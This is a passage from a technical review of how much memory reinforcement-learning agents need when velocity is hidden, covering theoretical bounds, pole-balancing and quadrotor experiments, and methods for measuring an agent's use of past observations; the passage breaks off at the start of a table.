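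The remedy is to vary the odds. The agent now chooses between a prize if the event occurs and a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability $\lambda$. A good agent prefers the event as long as $\lambda$ is below $\theta$, so the point at which it switches reveals $\theta$. If the experimenter uses $K$ evenly spaced values of $\lambda$ and takes the fraction of times the agent prefers the event as an estimate of $\theta$, the mean squared error is at most

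$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. With ten values and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of just 0.01 raises this limit to 0.15. With a single value, the limit is 0.5 even for a perfect agent, which is no better than knowing which side of one half the probability lies on.

The bets are the main obstacle to applying these theorems to a balancing agent. The theorems assume a finite number of states, which a fine grid of positions and velocities could approximate. But they also assume that the agent accepts a wide range of bets as goals and does well on them. An agent trained to balance one pendulum has only that goal, and it never has to bet on where the pendulum would be after a step of zero torque. Nayebi states explicitly that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states if its goals never test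 the difference.

### Knowing the rules and knowing the present state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends earlier work by Richens, Everitt and Abel, who showed that one can reconstruct an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that handles enough different goals.

To estimate the probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, the experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. The agent can start with action $a$, in which case the transition must occur at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts, or with action $b$, in which case the transition must occur more than $k$ times. The agent's first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The experimenter varies $k$ to find where the agent's choice switches, and estimates the probability from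 that point. The error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The proof carries over to agents that can't see the true state because they can pursue these goals optimally while ignoring all their observations, which limits the proof's relevance to memory. After the first action, moving at random is optimal, since the agent has unlimited time and can reach every state from every other. The goals also refer to true states, so, as Cifuentes notes, the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. The result could fail if the goals referred to observations instead. For example, if every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so we can't infer them from its choices.

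For the point mass, the theorem would concern whether the agent knows the rules of motion, for example that a force of 1 N adds 0.1 m/s per step. An agent can store these rules in its fixed weights without tracking the mass's current velocity.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a result about memory itself. A hidden condition, called a domain, stays fixed throughout an episode and changes how actions work. Suppose two domains call for different actions in the same state, every near-optimal policy is likely to visit that state, and choosing the wrong action there reduces the return by at least a certain amount. Then if one policy is close enough to optimal in both domains, the probability distribution of its memory on reaching that state must differ between them. The closer the policy is to optimal, the less the two distributions can overlap.

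ForkWorld illustrates this. It is a corridor that leads to a fork with a goal at the end of one arm. In one domain the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. An agent without memory reached the goal in 19 per cent of test episodes. An agent that saw the three most recent steps reached it in 88 per cent, and two recurrent agents reached it in 75 and 78 per cent. When given the domain label, a memoryless agent always succeeded, but a recurrent agent succeeded in only 78 per cent of episodes. The failures of the recurrent agents without the label may therefore come more from training difficulties than from missing information.

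Yamin and colleagues then trained a probe to identify the domain from each agent's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit its accuracy was at chance for every agent, because nothing in the corridor distinguishes the domains. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 per cent for agents with memory and stayed at 50 per cent for the memoryless one. This result supports the reasoning behind the theorem, although the theorem doesn't strictly predict it. The theorem compares the agent with one that knows the domain from the start, and an agent that isn't told the domain can't match that performance on its first visit to the fork.

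A fixed domain is more like an unknown pole length than a velocity. Yamin and colleagues assume that, within a domain, what the agent observes is enough to predict what happens next. Where it isn't, they add the missing information to the observed state. For an agent that observes only position, this would mean supplying the velocity information in advance.

### What one balancing task requires

The central step in these proofs is that an agent with the same memory must act in the same way. This holds without bets or a range of goals, so it applies directly to the point mass with the earlier cost, $p^2 + u^2$ added up over time. For the alias pair at $p = 1$, the best continuous force, $-p - \sqrt2\,v$, is +0.41 N when the mass is approaching and −2.41 N when it is moving away. An agent that can't tell the two apart must apply the same force in both cases. If it applies −1 N for one step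 and then acts optimally, it adds about 0.2 to the lowest possible total cost, which is 0.83 when the mass is approaching and 4.83 when it is moving away.

The added penalty for merging two velocities grows with the square of the difference between them. Merging velocities 0.1 m/s apart for one step adds only about 0.0005. In a single balancing task, the agent therefore has a strong reason to distinguish fast approach from fast retreat but very little reason to distinguish nearby speeds, and it can earn almost the full reward with a coarse memory of motion.

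### The least memory that reproduces a behaviour

In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask how much a recurrent agent must remember to reproduce a given expert policy exactly. They measure memory in bits and count only information that the current observation doesn't provide. One bit is enough to tell two equally likely cases apart.

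Li and colleagues group together all states that produce the same observation and in which the expert acts the same way. They call this grouping the behavioural quotient. To choose the expert's action at a single moment, an agent needs no finer information than the observation and the group.

A recurrent agent may need more, because it can't recover what it has discarded. In one of their tasks, a robot arm sees an early cue that shows on which side to grasp an object and in which of two slots to place it. While the arm then waits, the expert does the same thing in all four cases, so the current action requires no memory. But the agent has to carry two bits until the grasp. Afterwards it needs one bit for the slot, and after placing the object it needs none.

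Future observations can reduce what the agent must remember. If the slot will be shown again before the arm has to use it, the agent doesn't need to carry that bit. Li and colleagues let two histories share a memory state if they have the same current observation and action, and if they can still share a state after every continuation that could follow both. A later observation that can follow only one of the histories tells them apart by itself. These conditions usually sort histories into clear groups, but sometimes history A can share a state with B, and B with C, while A and C must stay apart. Finding the minimum number of memory states then takes a harder search over possible groupings.

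They also trained networks whose only memory was one code from a small set, with a penalty for carrying information. In one task, a hidden mass with up to 512 possible values changed how the arm moved but never which action the expert chose. With 512 masses, the codes carried about 0.03 bits during the grasp, when zero were required. So a hidden physical variable can affect the motion and still be almost absent from a successful agent's memory. The penalty probably contributed to this, and ordinary recurrent agents don't have one. Even with the penalty, the networks often kept more information than they needed. On the waiting task, successful agents trained without extra help carried 1.38 bits after the grasp, when one was enough.

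The minimum applies to one specified expert. A reinforcement-learning agent can find a different policy that needs less memory or a different kind of memory. For example, the point-mass policy described earlier stores only whether the step is odd or even.

### A velocity that needs one bit

Suppose that the force on the point mass cannot exceed 1 N in either direction, and that the aim is to bring the mass to rest at the origin as quickly as possible. The best strategy is to push towards the origin with full force and then brake with full force. When the mass is to the right of the origin, the rule is

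$$u = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } v > -\sqrt{2p}, \\ +1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold is the velocity from which full braking just stops the mass at the origin. It is −1 m/s at $p = 0.5$ and −1.41 m/s at $p = 1$. Given the position, the agent needs to know only whether its velocity is above or below the threshold, which takes at most one bit. It doesn't need to distinguish the alias pair at $p = 1$, because the best force is −1 N at both −1 and +1 m/s. Under the quadratic cost, each velocity at a given position has its own best force, so an agent that copies the best policy exactly has to distinguish them all.

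Suppose the agent applies this rule every 0.1 s, so it switches slightly late. With exact readings, one bit is still enough, even though the agent must compare a new velocity with a new threshold at the next step. If two histories share a position and a force but differ in velocity, their next positions will differ. From the second reading onwards, the agent can therefore store just the current position and one bit. When the next reading arrives, it uses the two positions and the last force to find which side of the threshold the velocity is on, and stores the answer as the new bit. The stored position takes up space in the network, but it adds nothing to the count because it equals the current observation. The only information about velocity in the hidden state is then which side of the threshold it is on.

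The agent must remember more if the sensor readings stop. Suppose the mass is at $p = 1$, its velocity is somewhere between −1 and +1 m/s, and the sensor is about to stop giving readings for 2.5 seconds. The right force now is −1 N at every velocity in that range, so the current action requires no memory of velocity. But the agent must start braking after 0.2 s if the velocity is −1 m/s and after 2.2 s if it is +1 m/s, a range of about 20 steps. If all velocities in the range are equally likely, the agent has to remember a little over four bits when the readings stop.

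### Memory stored in the body

These counts cover only what the network stores, but an agent can also store information outside the network. Li and colleagues found a policy that used the position of the robot's arm to record which slot was correct. While the arm carried the object, the average distance between its positions for the two slots grew from 0.04 cm to 2.07 cm. The policy could then identify the correct slot from its current observation. A point-mass agent could similarly record a cue by waiting one centimetre to the left or right of a target.

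Information can also reach the agent through a flaw in the observations. When Li and colleagues tested this by shifting the object's observed height 8 mm up or down depending on the correct slot, success rose from 59 to 96 per cent. A high score on a memory task is therefore weak evidence that the network remembers anything. If the arm's position holds the information, erasing the hidden state will not remove it.

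## How much does memory help when velocity is hidden?

Theory gives the minimum an agent must remember, but not how much a trained agent benefits from remembering it. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to measure this benefit by hiding velocities from agents that must balance or steer something. The measured benefit varies widely, partly because hiding velocity also changes how hard the task is to learn.

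### Double pole balancing

For many years the standard test was double pole balancing. Two poles, 1 m and 0.1 m long, stand on hinges on a cart, and every 0.02 s a network pushes the cart with a force of up to 10 N. The network has to keep both poles within 36 degrees of vertical and the cart on a 4.8 m track. It can balance both poles because their different lengths make them react differently to the same push. In the harder version, the network receives the cart's position and the two pole angles, but not the cart's velocity or the poles' angular velocities.

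Most of the early successes came from neuroevolution, which breeds networks by selection and mutation. In 2008 Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen compared many methods by how many balancing attempts, or evaluations, each needed to find a network that could balance for 100,000 steps, about 33 minutes of simulated time. Their method, CoSyNE, evolves each connection weight in a separate population. It needed 954 evaluations on average when the network received the velocities as input and 1,249 when it did not, an increase of 31 per cent.

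These counts measure how long the search took, not how much memory helps. The evolved networks in the harder version were all recurrent, so the comparison includes no network without memory. Hiding the velocities also removes inputs, which leaves fewer weights to set. Guessing weights at random took about 474,000 evaluations with velocities and 415,000 without.

A network could also pass the test without estimating velocity. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Neural Network Topologies*, describe how a network can move the cart quickly back and forth to keep the poles wiggling in the air. They note that this doesn't require computing the missing velocities. To discourage it, Gruau and colleagues, who first tackled the task in 1996, had added a damping term to the score. For a network that balances for $t$ of 1,000 steps, with $t$ at least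 100, the score is

$$0.1\,\frac{t}{1000} + 0.9\,\frac{0.75}{\sum\left(|x|+|\dot x|+|\theta_1|+|\dot\theta_1|\right)},$$

where the sum runs over the last 100 steps, $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta_1$ is the long pole's angle, and a dot marks a velocity. Suppose two networks both balance for all 1,000 steps. If the four quantities add up to 0.01 per step, the score is about 0.77. If they add up to 0.1 per step, it is about 0.17.

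The next table gives the average number of evaluations with each score. CMA-ES repeatedly adjusts the distribution from which it draws new weights, and ESP evolves each neuron in its own population. *Discover & eXplore Neural Network (DXNN) Platform, a Modular TWEANN* (Sher, 2010) introduced DXNN, which evolves the network's connections as well as its weights.

| Search method | Velocities visible | Velocities hidden | Velocities hidden, damping score |
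|---|---|---|---|
| CoSyNE | 954 | 1,249 | 3,416 |
| CMA-ES | 895 | 3,521 | 6,061 |
| ESP | 3,800 | 7,374 | 26,342 |
| DXNN | 703 | 2,341 | 2,394 |
| Random guessing | 474,329 | 415,209 | 1,232,296 |

Gomez and colleagues write that the damping score is meant to force the network to compute the pole velocities. The damping score nearly tripled the number of evaluations for CoSyNE but raised it by only 2 per cent for DXNN. The extra evaluations therefore probably don't measure how hard it is to compute the velocities, since one would expect that difficulty to raise the number by a similar factor for every method.

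The damping score also rewards stillness, which a network can achieve without estimating velocity. The point-mass policy that alternates between two gains would do well on this kind of score because it brings the mass to rest, even though it remembers only whether the step is odd or even.

One of the networks that Stanley and Miikkulainen evolved with the damping score also doesn't store each velocity separately. Its single hidden unit, which connects to itself, tracks how fast the difference between the two pole angles is changing. This indicates whether the poles are falling towards or away from each other, which was enough to control them. Like the point-mass agent, which stores only the weighted sum it needs to choose a force, the network stores one combination of the hidden quantities.

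The starting conditions may also have made the task easier. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, point out that most studies started every attempt from the same state, at rest, with the long pole tilted by about 4 degrees. When every attempt starts this way, position can largely determine velocity. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested their winning networks from 625 other starting states, which included different velocities of the cart and the long pole. On average, the networks kept the poles up for 20 seconds from 286 of these states (46 per cent).

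### Hidden velocities in deep reinforcement learning

Later work used larger networks trained with gradients. In *Variational Recurrent Models for Solving Partially Observable Control Tasks*, Han, Doya and Tani (2019) used a pendulum, a cart with one pole, and several simulated walking robots. Each task had one version that hid all the velocities and another that showed only velocities. A memoryless agent failed to solve the pendulum and cart tasks when velocities were hidden.

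When the robots' velocities were hidden, an agent with an LSTM did about as well as Han and colleagues' more elaborate agent, which trained a separate recurrent model to predict observations and rewards. The researchers explain that differences between successive positions and joint angles already give the velocities, so the separate model could add little. They also report that the agent could solve the tasks without accurate predictions from that model.

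When only velocities were visible, their agent did much better than the LSTM agent on the robots. Recovering position from velocity takes a longer memory than recovering velocity from position. In the point mass, two positions and the last force give the exact velocity. But to find its position from velocity readings, the agent has to add up all its movement since the start, and it also has to know where it started.

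The pendulum result is harder to interpret because the agent with the separate model also received the previous reward as an input. In the standard pendulum task, the reward penalizes the square of the angular velocity, so this input carries some information about speed that the observation was supposed to hide.

### A quadrotor with four kinds of velocity reading

Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, measured the benefit of memory more directly. They trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) to follow a moving reference point. The controller set the total thrust and three rotation rates every 0.05 s, and each episode lasted 32 steps, or 1.6 s. The quadrotor started with a random velocity relative to the reference, so the controller could not know that velocity in advance.

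The controller was a small Transformer, which stores a set of numbers for every earlier step and uses them to choose each action, whereas a recurrent network compresses the past into one hidden state. Li and colleagues trained it under four conditions: with exact velocity readings, with random errors of 0.05 m/s in those readings, with random errors of 0.20 m/s, and with velocity hidden. In the hidden condition, they removed only the linear velocity. The controller still received its position relative to the reference, its orientation, its angular velocity, and the reference's velocity.

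Each condition had 16 controllers trained from different random seeds. The experiment also included versions with less memory, and versions that kept the full memory but received no learning signal through it. The table shows how each change affected the average squared position error, compared with the full controller under the same condition.

| Change to the controller | Exact velocity | Error of 0.05 m/s | Error of 0.20 m/s | Hidden velocity |
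|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | −0.3% | +2.7% | +38% | +107% |
| Memory of the previous step only | −0.3% | +1.3% | +32% | +31% |
| Full memory, no learning signal through it | −0.2% | +3.3% | +27% | +34% |

Memory made almost no difference when the agent observed its exact velocity. When velocity was hidden, removing memory roughly doubled the squared error, making the typical distance from the reference about 44 per cent larger. Remembering one earlier step recovered most of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues note that this is consistent with a velocity estimate based on little more than the difference between two positions.

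The full controllers' median squared error was 11 per cent higher with velocity hidden than with exact velocity, so memory made up for most of the missing information. With velocity errors of 0.20 m/s, it was 30 per cent higher than with exact velocity. A controller given these inaccurate readings could have ignored them and matched the controller given none, since its position readings were equally good, but it apparently didn't learn to do this within the 1,000 training updates.

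### Two routes for the learning signal

Unlike removing memory, blocking the learning signal through memory doesn't take away information. The controller performs the same computations and can still read everything it has stored, so the 34 per cent increase in error comes entirely from the effect on learning.

Training used a differentiable simulator, which calculates how a small change in any action would affect later tracking errors. When the gradient from a late error reaches the memory of an earlier step, it can continue in two ways. It can adjust the weights that determine what the network writes into memory, which Li and colleagues call representation credit. It can also pass through the stored observation to the quadrotor's physical state at that step, and then to the earlier actions that produced that state, which they call closed-loop credit.

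In the point mass, suppose the agent stores a multiple of an earlier position, $n = w\,p_j$, and later applies the force $u = c\,n$. The effect on the force of a small change in the weight $w$ is

$$\frac{du}{dw} = c\,p_j + c\,w\,\frac{dp_j}{dw}.$$

The term $c\,p_j$ is the representation credit, the effect of storing the same position differently. The remaining term, the closed-loop credit, arises because $w$ also influenced the earlier forces, so changing $w$ would have put the mass at a different position.

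With velocity hidden, blocking representation credit raised the quadrotor's error by 26 per cent and blocking closed-loop credit raised it by 15 per cent. In 16 further seeds the increases were 20 and 19 per cent, so it is unclear which route matters more. The researchers also ran those 16 seeds with the credit signal multiplied by 0.8 for every physical step it crossed, which leaves about a tenth of it after ten steps. With this weaker signal, blocking closed-loop credit no longer raised the error, but blocking representation credit raised it in every seed, by a median of 26 per cent. Weakening the signal also raised the full controller's error to 1.6 to 1.9 times its previous level.

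When Li and colleagues blocked the learning signal for all but the four most recent stored steps, a span of 0.2 s, the error was only 2.5 per cent higher than with the full controller.

They suggest that the memory works mainly as an estimator trained for the task. This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because they measured tracking errors and learning signals, not the memory's contents. The results also show that memory can help even without training the network what to store. Full memory with no learning signal through it still provided about two-thirds of the benefit. The network stores its processed observations anyway, and later steps can learn to read them. Wang and colleagues' results with frozen recurrent units also support this.

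### An aircraft and an unstable cart

Results from two other systems limit how far the quadrotor findings extend. One was a simulated fixed-wing aircraft flying towards a target with its velocity hidden. Blocking closed-loop credit raised the median error by only 0.3 per cent, and blocking both routes raised it by 5.8 per cent, with an increase in 11 of 16 seeds. Velocity still mattered. In four trial runs with the controller's full memory, the aircraft's error was 2 to 2.5 times as large with velocity hidden as with exact velocity, so memory made up for the missing reading much less well than it did in the quadrotor.

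The other system was a cart balancing one pole while following a moving reference. Near the upright position, a small tilt grows by 22 per cent at each step, or about 580-fold over an episode, and this made training erratic. In 23 of 64 runs with velocity hidden, the error fell and then rose again to at least twice its lowest value. Li and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about the two routes from this system.

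The cart's controller usually did worse when it was given exact velocities. The median final error was 5.36, compared with 0.17 when velocity was hidden, and 14 of 16 seeds ended with a larger error. This more likely reflects unstable training than a benefit from hiding velocity, because training was even less stable with exact velocities and the learning signals grew enormously.

### What a memoryless policy cannot do and what it fails to learn

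An agent without memory may do badly because no memoryless policy is good enough, or because training fails to find one that is. Gözel separates these causes in the linear system described earlier, where the hidden variable pushes the observed one but is not a velocity. The best memoryless policy there has a cost only 10 per cent above the optimum, but the learning algorithm settles on one that reacts far too strongly and has a cost 49 per cent above the optimum. The missing information therefore accounts for about a fifth of the excess cost, and learning for the rest.

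The overreaction comes from the critic, the part of the algorithm that predicts future cost. The hidden variable makes large values of the observed variable persist, and the critic can fit this persistence only by making its predicted cost curve too steep. At the best memoryless policy, the curve is too steep by a factor of fifteen.

Making the algorithm look further ahead fixes this. The algorithm can add up the actual costs over a set time, called the lookahead, and use the critic to estimate the rest. In Gözel's calculation, the learned policy's cost is roughly a third higher than the best memoryless policy's when the lookahead is about 1 s, and 1.5 per cent higher when it is about 4 s. The lookahead has to be a few times as long as the hidden variable stays correlated with its own past, which is about 1 s here.

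Giving the agent a memory did not have the same effect. Gözel trained neural networks with proximal policy optimisation for ten million steps. Some networks received only the current observation, while others received the last 32 observations, which contain the information needed to estimate the hidden variable. With the shorter of two lookaheads, the median cost was 0.3175 without the window of past observations and 0.3165 with it. With the longer lookahead, the medians were 0.2338 and 0.2265. No agent did better than the best memoryless policy, which has a cost of 0.2196, so the agents with a window apparently failed to use the extra information.

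These experiments cover one family of tasks and one learning algorithm, and include no recurrent networks. In an earlier implementation and a shorter training run, agents with a window did reach the level of the best memoryless policy at the shorter lookahead. A memory that brings no improvement may still contain useful information that the agent has not learned to use. In the quadrotor, too, a change in training could matter as much as missing information. With velocity hidden, blocking the learning signal through all observations raised the error by 107 per cent, as much as removing memory did. It raised the error by 75 per cent even with exact velocity, when the controller did not need memory.

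### Equal scores from different memories

The point mass allows a comparison without training. The mass starts at rest at $p = 1$, and the cost is again $p^2 + u^2$ added up over time, here for 20 s. Applying no force costs 20. The memoryless policy $u = -p$ costs about 35, because the mass keeps swinging and the agent keeps pushing. Among memoryless policies of the form $u = -kp$, the best has a gain $k$ of about 0.013 and costs about 7.9.

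A policy that uses the exact velocity, $u = -p - 1.4v$, has a cost of 1.47. The best of these memoryless policies has a cost more than five times as high, so information from the past is clearly useful for this task. Using $u = -p$ for the comparison would greatly exaggerate the value of velocity information.

Several kinds of memory can supply that information. An agent with the one-number observer produces the same forces as the policy with exact velocity, and so has the same cost, if it starts with the correct estimate of zero velocity. It stores a mixture of position and velocity. An agent that stores only the previous position and applies $u_t = -15p_t + 14p_{t-1}$ has a cost less than half a per cent higher. In the quadrotor experiments, the differences between seeds were many times larger than that, so comparing trained agents' scores would not reveal which of these memories an agent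 uses.

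## How can the use of past positions be measured from inputs and actions?

Agents with different memories can earn almost the same score, but a record of what each agent observed and did contains much more than its score. From such a record, researchers can work out how the force depends on earlier positions. The point-mass policy that remembers one position,

$$u_t = -15\,p_t + 14\,p_{t-1},$$

is a useful check on any method of this kind, because its use of the past is known exactly.

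### Regression on past positions

One can fit the recorded forces with a weighted sum of the current and earlier positions,

$$u_t = \sum_j c_j\,p_{t-j},$$

where $c_j$ is the weight at lag $j$, that is, on the position $j$ steps ago. If the mass has been moving at a steady velocity $v$, its position $j$ steps ago was $p_t - 0.1\,j\,v$. Substituting this gives

$$u_t = \Big(\sum_j c_j\Big)\,p_t \;-\; 0.1\Big(\sum_j j\,c_j\Big)\,v.$$

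The example policy has weights −15 and 14, so its coefficients are −1 on position and −1.4 on velocity. Its velocity gain, the change in force per unit of velocity at a fixed position, therefore has size 1.4. A memoryless policy has a weight only at lag 0, so its velocity gain is zero.

The trouble is that a well-controlled mass moves so smoothly that each position is almost predictable from the ones before. Without noise, every position under this policy satisfies

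$$p_t = 1.925\,p_{t-1} - 1.005\,p_{t-2} + 0.07\,p_{t-3}.$$

Replacing $p_t$ in the policy with the right-hand side gives

$$u_t = -14.875\,p_{t-1} + 15.075\,p_{t-2} - 1.05\,p_{t-3}.$$

This formula fits the record perfectly, although it doesn't use the current position. A regression on four successive positions therefore has no unique solution. The two gains are less affected than the individual weights. The false formula gives gains of 0.85 and 1.21 instead of 1 and 1.4.

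Random disturbances solve the problem by making each position partly unpredictable. Noise in the agent's actions helps only a little, because a random force of 0.35 N moves the next position by less than 2 mm. It works better to add an independent error to each position reading before the agent receives it, and then regress the forces on the altered readings. If these errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm, then with 10,000 steps and action noise of 0.35 N, the standard error of the weight on the current reading is at most 0.35, compared with at least 1.4 without the added errors.

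The regression should also include past forces if the agent has access to them. A policy that applies $-p_t - 1.4\,v_t$ with the exact velocity can be written as

$$u_t = -15\,p_t + 14\,p_{t-1} - 0.07\,u_{t-1}.$$

It differs from the example policy only in the small last term. Leaving the force out of the regression shifts the force's effect onto older positions and gives estimated gains of about 0.93 and 1.31.

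A trained network isn't linear, so the fitted weights are average slopes over the situations in the record. They can be misleading if the agent switches abruptly. For example, the time-optimal agent always pushes with +1 N or −1 N, so its fitted velocity gain depends largely on how often the mass is near the switching threshold in the record.

### Shifting the position reading

An experimenter can find the velocity gain without a regression by adding a constant $d$ to every position reading from some step on. At the first shifted step, the agent has $p_t + d$ and the unshifted $p_{t-1}$, as if the mass had jumped. The shift changes the example policy's force by $-15d$. One step later, both readings include the shift, so it changes the force by only $-15d + 14d = -d$.

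The lasting change of $-d$ is the agent's response to the apparent displacement. The extra $-14d$ in the first step is its response to a false velocity. A jump of $d$ within 0.1 s looks like a velocity of $10d$, and multiplying this by the coefficient of −1.4 gives $-14d$. With a shift of 1 cm, the force changes by −0.15 N in the first step and by −0.01 N from then on. A memoryless policy $u = -kp$ changes its force by $-kd$ at every step after the shift, with no extra change in the first.

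In a live run, the changed force soon alters the mass's motion, so later readings differ for a reason other than the shift. The experimenter can avoid this by replaying a recorded episode to the agent twice, once with the shift and once without, and not applying the agent's new forces to the mass. If the agent's inputs include past forces, both replays should use the recorded ones.

The duration of the excess shows how the agent spreads its use of past positions over time. For example, an agent that applies $-p - 1.4\hat v$, where $\hat v$ comes from the observer with $L = 2$, has a reaction to the false velocity that is smaller at first but lasts longer.

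| Agent | Weights on $p_t$, $p_{t-1}$, $p_{t-2}$, … | Velocity gain | Change in force after a 1 cm shift (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, $u = -p$ | −1 | 0 | −0.010 at every step |
| Remembers one position | −15, 14 | 1.4 | −0.150, then −0.010 |
| Observer with $L = 2$ | −3.80, 0.56, 0.45, 0.36, … | 1.4 | −0.038, −0.032, −0.028, … towards −0.010 |

The excess adds up to −0.14 N for both agents with memory. For any linear agent whose weights fade with age, the total excess equals the coefficient on velocity times $d/0.1$. The total therefore gives this coefficient, and the time over which the excess builds up indicates how far back in time the agent uses positions.

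An excess can also come from other kinds of memory. An agent that cancels a steady wind by summing past position errors would keep changing its force for as long as the shift lasted. A sudden jump may also be unlike anything in the network's training. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, found that unfamiliar observations can contaminate a recurrent network's memory and disturb its actions long afterwards. Repeating the test with small shifts of several sizes and both signs helps, because a response to velocity should grow in proportion to the shift and reverse with it. Increasing the shift by the same small amount at each step avoids the jump and gives the agent readings consistent with a steady false velocity.

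### Memory Lens

*Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) measures an agent's use of the past in bits, by observing the agent without changing its readings. The measure is based on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Specifically, it measures how much information the history adds about the action $A_t$ once the current observation $X_t$ is known. For a memoryless policy, this is zero.

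Dann and colleagues split this information by age. Let $Z_t$ stand for the observation, action and reward at step $t$. Then

$$M_i = I(A_t;\, Z_{t-i} \mid X_t, Z_{t-i+1}, \dots, Z_{t-1})$$

is the information that step $t-i$ adds once all the later steps are known. They estimate it by counting how often each combination of values occurs in the record.

Chance coincidences make such an estimate positive even when the agent has no memory. To allow for this, Dann and colleagues replace every action with a random draw from the agent's overall mix of actions, recompute $M_i$, and repeat this 100 times. They count the original estimate as significant if it is at least the 95th smallest of the 100 values. Because the random draws also remove the link between the action and the current observation, the test compares the agent with one that ignores its observations. A memoryless agent that reacts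 to the current observation would be a closer comparison.

They applied the method to deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each available action, on 49 Atari games. They trained a network on each game for 50 million steps and then recorded it playing 10,000 games. The network received the current screen and the three before it, and chose a random action 5 per cent of the time. The networks' use of the three earlier screens differed sharply between games.

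The sum of all the $M_i$ also limits how small the agent's memory can be. Suppose the memory can be in $K$ different states, and let $Y$ be its state just before the agent reads the current observation. The history can affect the action only through $Y$, so

$$\sum_{i\ge 1} M_i = I(A_t;\, \text{history} \mid X_t) = I(A_t;\, Y \mid X_t) \le H(Y) \le \log_2 K.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the memory state in bits. The inequalities hold because an action cannot give more information about the memory state than the total uncertainty about it, and because $K$ states can hold at most $\log_2 K$ bits. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's design, so the bound applies to every agent that behaves in this way. The actual memory may have to be larger because an agent, like the robot arm in the work on minimal behavioural memory, may carry information that affects only a later action.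 Dann and colleagues also prove that the bound still holds when only moments selected using the history and the current observation are used, so an experimenter can concentrate on situations where memory should matter most.

For the point mass, suppose the agent adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 N to its forces. Suppose also that, at a given position, the velocities in the record are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. With a velocity gain of 1.4, this spread changes the force by 0.7 N, twice the noise. The information is

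$$\tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{0.7^2}{0.35^2}\right) = \tfrac12\log_2 5 \approx 1.2 \text{ bits}.$$

All of the policy's use of past positions appears in $M_1$, because the policy uses nothing older than the previous position. The bound then implies that the memory needs at least three states.

The result depends heavily on the record. If only the agent's own noise moves the mass, the velocities at a given position vary by only about 0.07 m/s, and the same policy yields about 0.05 bits. If every episode follows exactly the same path and position determines velocity along it, the history adds nothing. A low value may therefore mean that the agent rarely had a reason to use its memory. The result also depends on the size of the agent's noise. Without noise, the information would be infinite, because the remembered position could be calculated exactly from the forces.

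The counting method needs values that recur, so a researcher would have to sort continuous position readings into bins. But if the bins are 10 cm wide, the previous position helps to show where in its bin the current position lies, so even a memoryless agent appears to use the past. Pooling the records of two different memoryless agents has the same effect, because earlier actions reveal which of the two is acting.

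The information may also concern something other than past positions. In a pooled record of the policy that alternates between $u = -150p$ and $u = +100p$, the next rule can be predicted from the previous action, so Memory Lens would measure up to one bit. In the shift test, however, this agent's response alternates between $-150d$ and $+100d$, with no extra reaction to the jump.

*Divide-and-Remember* (2026) uses the same kind of information as a design goal for robots that learn from an expert. The task fixes how much information the history provides about the expert's actions, and the memory should retain as much of it as possible. Training the robot's policy and memory together to reduce errors in the predicted action can achieve this without specifying what to remember.

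### Temporal Range

If the network itself is available, a researcher can compute how sensitive each action is to each earlier observation. In a linear agent these sensitivities are the sizes of the lag weights. One can summarise them for a single action by the mean lag,

$$\frac{\sum_j j\,|c_j|}{\sum_j |c_j|}.$$

For the example policy, this is 14/29, or about 0.48, steps. For the agent with the $L = 2$ observer, it is 2.1 steps, although both agents have the same velocity gain.

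*Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) bases its measure on this average and proves that, for linear maps, it is the only score that satisfies two conditions. A map that depends only on the input $k$ steps ago must score $k$, and a combination of maps that use different inputs must score the average of their scores, with each counted in proportion to the size of that map's weights.

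The mean lag is calculated from the sizes of the weights without their signs, so it doesn't show whether the agent uses past positions to brake. The policy $u_t = -0.5\,p_t - 0.5\,p_{t-1}$ has a mean lag of 0.5, almost the same as the example policy. But its coefficient on velocity is +0.05, so it pushes the mass slightly in the direction of motion instead of braking it, and the mass never settles.

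The measure in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' experiments is more complicated because it combines actions from a window of $T = 32$ steps. Let $J_{s,t}$ be the sensitivity of the action at step $s$ to the observation at step $t$. They compute

$$w_t = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T} |J_{s,t}|, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

The formula multiplies each weight by $T-t$, the number of steps from the observation to the end of the window. The number of steps from the observation to the action it affected is $s-t$, which can be much smaller. For example, in a window that ends at step 32, an observation at step 2 that affects only the action at step 3 is averaged in with a lag of 30 instead of 1.

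This affects the paper's main calibration test, Copy-$k$, in which the agent must output the observation from $k$ steps earlier. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues prove that Temporal Range equals $k$ exactly on this task, but their proof assumes that the agent produces an output only at the last step. An agent that copies perfectly at every step instead scores

$$\hat\rho = \frac{T-k}{\frac1k + \frac1{k+1} + \dots + \frac1{T-1}},$$

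which is 7.7 for $k = 1$. The point-mass policy also scores 7.7, because the only earlier position it uses is the previous one. The next table compares this formula with two of the trained networks, a GRU and a recurrent network called Long Expressive Memory (LEM).

| $k$ | Perfect copying at every step | LEM, measured | GRU, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
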